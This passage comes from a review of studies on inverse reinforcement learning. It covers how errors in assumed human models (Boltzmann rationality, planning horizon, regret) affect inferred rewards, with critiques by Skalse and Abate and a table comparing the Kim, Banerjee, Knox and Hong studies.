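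Those experiments used small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward when the conditions were likely to hold. The finding also held for a bias that the researchers derived from real human demonstrations, but other people in other tasks may depart from the assumed model in more harmful ways.

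Skalse and Abate object that the distance between parameters can be misleading. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. When rewards are very small, reversing their signs hardly changes the parameters but reverses the ranking. They also criticise the assumption that only one reward fits the data best, and say that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

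These objections limit what the positive result can guarantee. The measure that Skalse and Abate prefer has the opposite weakness, since it treats trivial and important preferences alike. A researcher with a particular use in mind can avoid both problems by simulating people who violate the assumption, inferring their rewards and calculating how much these people would lose if a system acted on the inferred rewards. This requires specifying the environment in which the system will act. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments magnify small errors in the reward, so nobody can bound the loss without knowing something about the environment.

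The simulations by Chan and colleagues, described earlier, also included a driving task. In that task, IRL that allowed for short-sightedness but assumed the wrong form of it still inferred the reward much better than IRL that assumed Boltzmann rationality. If this holds for real people, finding the general kind of bias may matter more than finding its exact formula.

On human data, Kim and colleagues found that changing the planning assumption changed the inferred reward only moderately. In the street game, the rewards from standard AIRL and the state-dependent model correlated at about 0.75 on average. Rewards from separate training runs of the same model correlated at about 0.80 for the state-dependent model and 0.85 for standard AIRL. Nobody knows these people's true rewards, so the agreement does not show that either reward is accurate. Kim and colleagues do not treat the inferred reward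 as the person's true reward or use it in environments with different dynamics.

### The studies against the checks

| Study | Assumption and rival | Human data | Recovery or identifiability | Other evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Full horizon; depth that varies with the situation | 52 and 47 people, with held-out rounds | Recovery of the depth weights only; no model recovery | Standard AIRL's simulated players cross the street too successfully | Rival outperforms standard AIRL; the full horizon is not contradicted |
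| Banerjee and colleagues | Unlimited attention; biased selection of objects | None for the drivers under test | Good recovery for most biases in simulated drivers | A restricted set of rewards fails to reproduce one simulated driver | Untested on people |
| Knox and colleagues | Summed reward; regret | Human comparisons of segments | Proof that regret can identify the reward and summed reward cannot | Regret leads to better learned rewards | Evidence against summed reward alone; regret needs tests with uncertain outcomes |
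| Hong and colleagues | An accurate human model; small departures from it | Demonstrations, used to derive one bias | Assumes that a single reward fits best | Small model errors cause small reward errors in the tested tasks | Measures the harm from a false assumption, not whether people violate it |
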